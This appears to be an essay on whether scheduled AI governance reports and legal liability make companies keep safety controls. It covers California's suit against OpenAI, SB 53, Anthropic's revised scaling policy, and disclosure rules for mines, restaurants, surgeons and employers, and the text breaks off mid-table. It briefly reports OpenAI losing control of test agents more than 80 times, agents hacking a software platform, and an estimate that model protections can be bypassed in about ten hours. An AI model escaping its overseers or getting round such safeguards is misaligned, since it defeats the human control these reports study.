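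The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy can be evidence that the public assurances were misleading, though it isn't automatically deceptive. The Attorney General sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and the complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53.

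The choice of law affects how much a company could owe. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, much less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

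OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents weren't necessarily cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. A yearly total in a governance report would have given readers that number without an investigation.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and denied stonewalling the state. No court has ruled on the allegations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who sees two possible benefits: a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement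 could keep much of that account from becoming public.

### Securities law

Unlike the state AI laws, securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them. It has become more relevant as AI developers go public. Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document for a public share sale, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as thezvi noted. Its shares began trading in November 2026.

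Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule, prohibits a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of its shares, or omitting a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Investors must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that this caused them a loss. The rule isn't limited to financial filings, so a false claim in a governance report could violate it. Liability is stricter for the registration statement, because investors who bought shares under it can sue the company over a material misstatement without proving intent.

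In securities law, a fact is material only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Courts therefore tend to reject claims over statements such as "we are committed to safety", reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

Investors would also struggle to sue over a policy change. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. Hollin could drop its filter without telling investors, unless its silence made another of its statements to them misleading, such as a claim in its latest annual filing that the filter covered every model.

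### Separate documents for legal compliance

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", so liability depends on which document counts as that framework. Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

Under this arrangement, California could seek a penalty if Anthropic broke its compliance framework, but probably not if it broke only the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the two documents gives a company much less protection when it makes false statements, because SB 53's ban on such statements covers claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. If a company announced that it had followed its voluntary policy when it hadn't, the Attorney General could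 act on the announcement.

Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic's compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary of a public exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. The argument is reasonable. A company can use a voluntary policy to try out a new test or set a security goal it might miss, but if each miss could lead to a state investigation and a $1 million penalty, its lawyers would probably cut the goal. OpenAI's reason seems more practical. According to Mondaq, it has described the three state laws as the beginnings of a "de facto national framework", and a single document can serve all three.

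Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployments. SB 53 may allow this, since a framework only has to describe how the company manages the risks from those deployments. If Calvin is right, the weakest enforceable rules apply to the models that outsiders see least. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one passed. That is some evidence that the company doesn't want to avoid legal duties, but it doesn't make the voluntary policy enforceable.

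Keeping two documents is defensible if readers can tell which promises have legal force. A governance report could add a field to each control showing this. The entry for Hollin's filter might read, "Required by the compliance framework on public models; required only by voluntary policy on the internal coding assistant." The changelog should also record any commitment that moves from the compliance document to the voluntary one, since its wording could stay the same while the state lost the power to enforce it. Outsiders also need the old versions, because without them they can't easily prove which rule was in force on the day of a suspected breach.

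### Whether liability makes reports vaguer

Penalties for false statements could make a report more accurate but less useful, because they give company lawyers a reason to prefer "we test our filters regularly" to "the filter blocked 97% of attacks". Someone could prove the figure false, while almost any testing would make the vaguer sentence true. The company can also leave the figure out if the law doesn't require it.

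Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated this incentive. One thought the penalty would do more good than harm as long as developers had to discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail, which SB 53 probably required. Another comment was that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject.

Studies disagree on whether the risk of lawsuits makes companies tell investors less. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, studied American states that made one type of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. Companies then issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results, which supports the fear that liability discourages disclosure. But Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, examined three other legal changes and found that companies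 issued fewer forecasts when they expected a lower risk of lawsuits, especially forecasts of bad news. One plausible explanation is that shareholders often sue over bad news that arrives late, so managers who fear a lawsuit publish it early.

Those two studies measure how much companies disclosed more than how specific they were. *Carrot or Stick?* by Nelson and Pritchard (2016) comes closer to measuring vagueness. It found that companies with a higher risk of lawsuits listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. These companies had an incentive to be specific, because federal law protects many forecasts if meaningful warnings accompany them. Liability therefore doesn't always make disclosure vaguer. The effect depends largely on whether a company also risks something by staying silent or gains something by giving details.

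SB 53 puts some pressure on companies to disclose, because a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that lies. But the law sets no clear minimum level of detail. Companies face no such pressure to publish a voluntary governance report, so the incentive to be vague is probably strongest there.

SB 53's good-faith exemption, which legislators added while the bill was under debate, is one remedy. It lets a company publish a precise figure without fearing a penalty for every honest mistake. Legislators could also follow the securities rule on forecasts by shielding safety goals from liability when they come with specific warnings, while keeping companies fully liable for false claims about the past. Neither remedy forces a company to publish anything specific. Requiring companies to give the date, method and result of each test would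 do more, because a company that wrote only "regularly" would break the law.

Companies can also reduce their legal risk by making more precise statements. If a filter gets worse in December, "Our filter blocks 97% of attacks" may become false, but "The filter blocked 1,164 of 1,200 attacks on 14 November 2026" will still be true.

### OpenAI's memorandum with California

Some of OpenAI's promises are in an agreement that it can't change on its own. Because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could complicate or even halt its 2025 plan to restructure its for-profit business (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). That October, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California Attorney General Rob Bonta that left its original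 nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business.

The memorandum is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Politico reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI had promised the committee only in its own framework, it could have deleted the promise and published a justification. To drop the committee under the memorandum, it would need the state's agreement or risk legal action for breaking the deal.

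In *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), advocates judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control in the memorandum's first year, but not their intent. The memorandum gave the foundation a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, which brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. The advocates also doubt that the foundation has properly staffed and resourced its Safety and Security Committee, as the memorandum requires.

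The advocates are critics of the restructuring, but the facts about the board are easy to check. Those facts also suggest why the two requirements worked differently. Anyone can see whether a company has appointed one independent director by a certain date, as OpenAI did. "Properly staffed" is much more open to argument, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing how many people the committee has and what they do.

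Enforcement also depends on the official who holds the agreement. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal (EyesOnOpenAI, *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI six months later, but the caption of his complaint cited general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not the memorandum. One possible reason is that the memorandum, as the advocates describe it, mostly covers directors and committees, while the lawsuit is about how OpenAI ran its tests. A clause requiring the company to monitor every experimental agent that could reach the internet would have been much more relevant to the Hugging Face case.

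## Whether a fixed reporting date makes safety controls last

Few safety promises are part of an agreement with an attorney general, so a company can usually drop a control at little legal risk. Supporters of scheduled reports hope that publicity will deter companies where the law doesn't. Their argument holds only if outsiders notice that the control is gone, some of them care, their reaction harms the company, and managers foresee that harm when deciding whether to drop the control.

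A report can help most by making controls visible, provided it lists them one by one. General accounts leave too much out. By Zhu's stricter count, companies failed to clearly announce 64% of the material changes to their safety frameworks. Whether anyone objects to a change depends on the control. Business customers may object to losing a security filter they rely on, but few outsiders would care about losing a filter on an internal coding assistant. Objections can change what a company does, as when OpenAI added surveillance clauses to its Pentagon contract within days of public criticism.

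The evidence that managers foresee the reaction comes from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that when colleagues considered exempting customers from the company's classifier guards or changing how the guards work, people often objected that the company would have to justify the change publicly in the next update to a May 2025 report on safeguards. This is the effect that supporters of scheduled reports describe, and it occurs before the update is published. However, this is one insider's recollection, and it doesn't include a count of how many changes the objection stopped.

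### The comparison a company makes

A company that weighs only its own costs will keep a control if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of keeping the control for a year, p is the chance that someone notices its removal, and L is the loss that follows if they do. Managers who value the control for its own sake can subtract that value from C.

Suppose Hollin, the fictional developer, is deciding whether to keep the biological-weapons filter on its public models. All the figures are invented.

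| Situation | C | p | L | p × L | Hollin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduled report | $3 million | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | Remove |
| Yearly report listing every control | $3 million | 80% | $20 million | $16 million | Keep |
| Same report, after a rival drops its filter | $18 million | 80% | $20 million | $16 million | Remove |
| Discovery certain | $18 million | 100% | $20 million | $20 million | Keep |
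| Discovery certain, more rivals without filters | $25 million | 100% | $20 million | $20 million | Remove |

At first Hollin keeps the filter, because the report makes it much more likely that its removal would be discovered. Then a rival drops its own filter and wins over customers whose harmless biology questions Hollin's filter keeps blocking. Keeping the filter now costs Hollin $18 million a year, and Hollin removes it knowing that it will probably have to explain the decision.

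Better disclosure could still make the filter worth keeping at that price by raising p, but p can't exceed 100%. Once the filter costs more than $20 million a year, only a larger loss, such as a heavier legal penalty, could make it worth keeping, no matter how detailed the report is.

Competition may also reduce L. If every rival has dropped its filter, an angry customer has nowhere better to go, and Hollin can describe the removal as normal practice. Obsolete quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who said in February 2024 that voluntary governance works only until companies get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over. On this view, C eventually exceeds L.

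The comparison treats a company as one person, but the manager who removes a filter may get credit for this quarter's sales and have moved to another job by the time the report appears.

### What the schedule adds

Outsiders sometimes learn from a leak or their own tests that a company has removed a safety control. With a fixed reporting date, they also know when to expect the company to say whether its controls are still in place. Staff know in advance that they will have to answer that question, and the company can't delay bad news until fewer people are paying attention.

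A fixed reporting date can also make specific executives answerable for the controls a company reports, which gives them a personal reason to ask what has changed since the last report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' systems already pose similar risks.

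Finally, regular reports help readers notice omissions. If last year's report listed 40 controls and this year's lists 39, readers can ask about the missing one. They can also notice when a whole report is missing. Anthropic published its first risk report on 24 February 2026 and its second on 14 August, ten days before its six-month deadline. If it hadn't published the second by September, anyone could have pointed out that it had broken its promise.

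### When silence is bad news

Economists have argued that companies might voluntarily disclose even bad results. Suppose five companies have filters that block 99%, 97%, 90%, 70% and 40% of attacks, and readers know these rates but not which company has which. If no company publishes its result, readers will assume that each filter blocks about the average, 79%. The company at 99% therefore gains by publishing. Readers then assume that the other four average 74%, so the company at 97% publishes too. The average for the remaining companies falls to 67%, so the company at 90% publishes, and then to 55%, so the company at 70% publishes. Only the company at 40% is left, and readers can infer from its silence that it has the worst filter.

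This process, known as unravelling, depends on several conditions that often fail for safety controls. One is that readers must know the company has the information. This condition failed when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic published its first risk report during that time but had not yet noticed the gap, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers could not tell whether its silence meant that the filters were working or that the company didn't know they weren't.

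Companies must also have no legitimate reason to stay silent. If some withhold good results because of a customer's contract or a real security risk, readers can't tell them apart from companies withholding bad results. Companies must be unable to lie convincingly, or the company at 40% will claim 95%. And readers have to notice the silence and act on it. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes, so fear of what readers might infer evidently doesn't make every company disclose.

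A fixed list of questions makes it easier to notice when a company leaves something out, and a required test date shows whether the company has a result at all. Readers still need an auditor to detect lies and check plausible excuses.

### How long a removal can stay unreported

If a company reports once a year and is equally likely to remove a control on any day, the removal goes unreported for six months on average and for up to twelve. The wait is longer if the reporting period ends before the report is published.

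| Reporting interval | Gap between period end and publication | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The averages apply only if controls are removed at random times. A company that wants to avoid attention will remove a control just after the reporting period ends, so the longest wait is a better guide to deliberately timed removals.

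The delay also weakens the incentive to keep the control. Suppose Hollin's filter costs $18 million a year and discovery is certain. Hollin kept the filter in the earlier table, which assumed that the $20 million loss would arrive within the year. With a 14-month wait, Hollin saves $21 million before anyone reads about the removal, which is more than it then loses. A company should therefore announce the removal of an important control within days and repeat the announcement in its annual report.

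A yearly snapshot can miss the removal of a safety control if the company restores it before the reporting period ends. Anthropic's rule that risk reports must also cover temporary changes is a good remedy.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known promise in any company's safety framework, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. According to GovAI, the first version of the framework allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same danger threshold.

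Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise and turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Like any company, Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as it clarified in April.

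Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether they were dangerous. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to reach the higher levels of protection. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

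According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. That created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models had not crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

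Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic would not have kept the promise, but they objected that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus at the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long review of the dispute by thezvi, includes both statements. Thezvi thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change early but did break promises. On this view, the old policy was enforced by the prospect of people getting angry if the company broke it, and aspirations are "weak precommitment devices" because they don't provoke the same anger.

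### A public change that happened anyway

Anthropic announced the decision on its website, and nearly all mainstream coverage treated it as a retreat. People cared, and Karnofsky had expected some of them to be upset. Supporters of disclosure could hardly ask for better conditions, yet Anthropic still dropped the promise, most likely because keeping it had come to have greater disadvantages than dropping it.

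Anthropic's growth makes that plausible. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's valuation, which rose from around $4 billion in September 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. If a pause destroyed, say, 5% of the company's value, it would have cost $200 million at the start and $19 billion by the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The writer, a disappointed customer, doesn't claim that the rising valuation caused the change, and the dates alone couldn't establish that. But to keep the promise in place, any loss from broken trust would have had to grow about as fast as the cost of a pause. In May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. They might have paid more had it kept the promise, but there is no sign that dropping it lowered the valuation much.

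Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Another explanation is therefore that Anthropic came to think a pause would make the world less safe. If so, it would have dropped the promise even if doing so badly damaged its reputation, and better reporting would not have changed the decision.

Cost alone doesn't explain which commitments a company keeps. Two days after the revision took effect, Dario Amodei refused to give up Anthropic's two restrictions on military use, despite the Pentagon's threats. The company kept these restrictions even though they had become very expensive, while dropping a promise that might have become expensive later. Perhaps it valued the restrictions more for their own sake, or expected a worse reaction from staff and customers if it gave way. Thezvi concludes that a company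 taking a particular stand now offers more hope than its promise to take one later.

The biological-weapons filters are closer to the controls that a governance report would list, and Anthropic has kept them. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to attack without something very like the policy, which got many departments to cooperate on a goal some didn't share. The filters also cost sales. In a reply to critics reproduced by thezvi, Dario Amodei wrote that they block enough harmless work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own looser limits. Anthropic therefore kept a control with a moderate cost but not a promise with a potentially enormous one, as the comparison predicts. Two cases at one company, described largely by its own staff, are weak evidence for that prediction.

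The case also can't show whether a fixed reporting date makes safety controls last. Anthropic introduced its regular risk reports in the same revision that removed the promise, so no reporting schedule was in place that could have protected it. The promise also concerned future safeguards, and GovAI points out that the revision didn't lower any already in place. A better test would compare similar companies with and without a reporting deadline, as some studies of other industries do.

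### Public goals in place of promises

Replacing a promise to pause with a risk report changes both the chance of discovery (p) and the resulting loss (L). Risk reports make outsiders more likely to learn that Anthropic is going ahead despite serious danger. But GovAI expects a report that admits unacceptable risk and still justifies a release to provoke less reaction than breaking a promise to pause. Suppose the chance of discovery rises from 60% to 90% while the loss halves from $10 billion to $5 billion. The expected loss (p × L) then falls from $6 billion to $4.5 billion, so the company has less financial reason to hold back even though discovery is more likely.

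Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* relies on milder pressure than having to stop training models. Its goals need many departments to work together, and the company hopes that stating them publicly will get them to do so. Karnofsky describes the incentive as embarrassment for the company, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He expects realistic goals to partly make up for the weaker pressure, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

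Anthropic's early results look good, but they are weak evidence that publication made anyone work harder. The company chose goals that the people involved thought they could achieve, and it grades its own progress. By April it had met two goals: launching ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. It finished another, on testing its own safeguards, on 6 October, almost three months before the target date, according to its archive. It also postponed part of its security work by four and a half months.

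In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits having wrongly doubted the company's risk reports, because the August edition disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. This is evidence that the reports are informative. Whether they also keep safety controls in place will become clearer when Anthropic considers removing an expensive one.

Regular reports could make a slow decline in safety controls harder to see. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports and roadmaps but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. If each edition compares controls only with the previous one, a series of small weakenings will each look minor. Companies should also compare each control with its state in the first edition that listed it.

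### Side effects of having to explain a removal

A company can avoid the consequences of dropping a promise by never making it. Karnofsky writes that the original policy should have been far less ambitious if people were going to treat every loosening as dishonourable. A governance report creates the same incentive to promise less, because the company may later have to explain removing any control it lists. Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and press for improvements to the weaker ones, but nothing in Anthropic's policy requires a report to be good. A company therefore deserves less credit for keeping all its listed controls if it listed few specific ones.

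Managers may also favour controls that are easy to report. To meet its security standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Limits on outgoing data are easier to report clearly and compare from year to year than fixes to 300 small weaknesses, even if the fixes prevent more harm.

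When people think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. For example, a company that has to report whether it tested a filter can run an easy test. If a bad result would mean publishing an embarrassing entry, staff will feel the kind of pressure that Karnofsky describes in connection with capability thresholds.

The opposite problem is a control that stays on the list because removing it would look bad. Suppose Hollin's filter catches only attacks that were common in 2025, and a new filter would catch those and the current ones. Running both would slow every answer. If Hollin expects headlines about a company "removing its weapons filter", it may keep the old filter and delay the new one. It can reduce this risk by reporting the change as a replacement, with results for both filters on the same attacks. Readers also need to judge the reason for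 a removal before criticising it.

### Controls that last and controls that protect

A fixed reporting date affects whether a safety control stays in force more than whether it prevents harm, because it is easier to see that a filter has been removed than that it has stopped working.

Anthropic's biological-weapons filters stayed in place throughout the eleven months when they missed contractors' conversations. Even where filters run, they may not stop a determined attacker. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka estimated that about ten hours' work would get past the protections on any model, a small fraction of the time a serious weapons project would need. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question, and the estimate dates from early 2026. Still, a filter could stay in place through every yearly report and have that weakness.

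Removing a control can also leave people no less safe, if the control did nothing or the company replaced it with something better. Counting the controls that remain from one report to the next would favour a company that kept a useless filter for ten years over one that removed or replaced it. To judge whether a reporting date has made anyone safer, readers need each control's test results, coverage and age.

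## What disclosure rules changed in other industries

Nobody has compared AI companies that must report on their safety controls every year with similar companies that don't have to. The closest causal evidence comes from rules that made information about mines, restaurants, surgeons and employers public.

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed among the organisations that a rule covered, then subtract the change among those it didn't cover:

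Effect = (after − before, covered) − (after − before, not covered)

If injuries fell from 10 to 7 in covered mines and from 10 to 8 in the others, the estimated effect is one fewer injury, not three. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The section required companies that own American mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list severe safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. American companies also had to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

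The mine regulator had been publishing all of this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues could therefore measure what changed when the same facts also appeared in a financial report (*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, 2016). They compared 2,726 mines belonging to companies under the rule with 23,533 other mines, using data from 2002 to 2013.

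Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, counting only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker or kept one away for at least a week. The drop in injuries amounts to roughly one fewer a year for every 500 full-time workers. But coal mines under the rule produced 7.1% less per hour worked, which the researchers convert into extra labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

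So mine owners accepted a moderate cost. For Hollin, the fictional AI developer with $2 billion in revenue, 0.9% would be $18 million a year, the amount its biological-weapons filter cost after a rival dropped its own. We can't tell from the study what owners would have done if safety had threatened a large part of their business.

Christensen and colleagues tested several other explanations. If inspectors had gone easier on companies that had to publish severe citations, minor citations, which companies didn't have to publish, should have risen or stayed level, but they also fell. Public anger after the disaster might have affected publicly traded companies more than private ones, but the two groups had responded alike to a 2006 law that followed similar disasters and covered every mine. However, owners under the rule became slightly more likely to close their most dangerous mines, so closures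 may explain some of the improvement.

The law may have had an effect because investors began reacting to information that was already public. Before the law, share prices barely moved when the regulator posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Afterwards, they fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. However, some of the price results are only weakly significant, and investors' reactions may not be the only cause, because the rule also made top managers sign off on the safety record every quarter.

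An AI company with public shareholders could easily copy this arrangement by putting the table of safety controls in its annual securities filing as well as in a separate governance report. The mine rule also has no materiality threshold, so managers can't leave out a severe citation by arguing that investors wouldn't care.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had visited restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998.

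*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. An A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before the cards. The study also reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

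The third result matters most because higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous. Jin and Leslie used the hospital figures to show that kitchens had really become cleaner.

Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the hospital result did not hold up. The original data began in 1995. A longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California just before then, and that illness was already falling when the grades were introduced. Contaminated eggs appear to have been the main cause of the outbreak. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

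Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the other southern counties as if they had introduced grading in 1998, and found much the same benefit even though none had. They also found that the model wrongly treated food-related illness and other digestive illness as following the same trend in the comparison area, when one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the estimated effect went from a fall of about 24% to roughly zero.

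In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of southern California. Jin and Leslie suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to nearby counties.

Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles seems unlikely to have caused the decline in foodborne illness across Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994. If grading were the cause, illness should have fallen first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere, as inspectors worked through more than 20,000 restaurants, but it fell everywhere at once. Handan-Nader and Ho also report that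 Jin and Leslie now accept the correction to the model as more trustworthy.

The challenge does not affect the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. An AI company's test results could likewise improve because its models got better or because its evaluators became more lenient.

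### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing bypass surgery results for individual surgeons and hospitals. Patients could use these report cards to avoid poor performers. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) describes the worry that surgeons could improve their results by turning away the patients most likely to die.

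In an invented example, a hospital operates on 1,000 heart patients. Surgery kills 1% of the 800 who are fairly healthy and 10% of the 200 who are very ill, so 28 patients die and the published death rate is 2.8%. The next year, with the same mix of patients, the surgeons operate only on the healthier 800, and the published rate drops to 1%. But if 15% of the very ill patients die under the treatment they get instead, total deaths rise from 28 to 38.

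States can adjust the figures for how ill each patient was, but this helps only if the adjustment captures everything the surgeon can see.

To get around the problem, Dranove and colleagues used national Medicare data on elderly patients at risk of needing heart surgery, not just those who had it. They found that the report cards led providers to select patients. Hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on the severely ill and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover, according to the University of Bristol's summary of the study.

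One benefit, NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains, was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But overall, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Anyone who looked only at the published death rates could have mistaken this for a success. Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run, and report cards might do better after hospitals have had years to improve.

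### Pay gaps in Denmark and Britain

Denmark passed a law in 2006 that required some firms to produce wage statistics by gender. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022), Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues compared firms under the law with firms outside it. They found that the pay gap fell by two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mostly because men's pay grew more slowly. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also found that the wage bill fell but profits didn't change, probably because productivity fell too.

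Britain's rule is closer to a governance report because the results are public. Since 2018, companies with at least 250 employees have had to post their average and median gender pay gaps on their websites and on a government portal. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) used the size threshold to compare employers and estimated that the rule closed 19% of the gap, which would reduce a 10% gap to about 8%. Employers under more public scrutiny seemed to reduce their gaps most, though the researchers call that evidence only suggestive.

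As in Denmark, the pay gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly. Women's pay did not rise, according to the American Economic Association. Whether the law succeeded depends on what people wanted from it, but the result shows that a company may choose the cheapest way to improve a published figure.

Another British study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021), found a more limited effect, with the pay gap narrowing only among firms with 250 to 499 employees. It compared the first year of reporting with the second, so it would have missed anything companies did before their first report, which may explain part of the difference in findings. It also notes that a large gap need not mean unequal pay for the same job, since men may hold more of the senior posts.

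### Britain's modern slavery statements

Of these cases, the British rule on modern slavery is the most similar to an annual governance report, and the least encouraging. Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large businesses to publish a statement each year on what they have done to keep slavery and trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The government hoped businesses would monitor suppliers rigorously, be open about risks and act when they found problems.

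But the Act doesn't prescribe what a statement must contain, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The only sanction is a court order to publish. In October 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* reported that the government had apparently never sought one. It also saw signs that businesses were doing less about modern slavery than before.

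According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act* (2021), companies published about 16,000 statements in the first five years, but 40% of those required to report did not comply. The centre, which campaigns on corporate conduct, found many statements too general to address the risks in a company's own industry. It concluded that the Act had not significantly improved company practices.

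The centre had no comparison group, and hidden forced labour is hard to count, so this isn't a causal estimate. But the *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, carried out for the government, supports the centre's account of the paperwork. It estimated that over a third of eligible firms weren't complying, and reported broad agreement among businesses and campaigners that weak enforcement and confusion about the rules were core reasons.

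Reform has been slow. In January 2021 the government announced that it would introduce fines, according to BIICL's *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*. In July 2026, Linklaters' *ESG quick guide* to the Act still listed fines and compulsory contents as proposals in a bill.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five features that could plausibly make a disclosure rule work. For pay gaps it uses the British rule.

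| | Mines | Restaurants | Surgeons | Pay gaps | Modern slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
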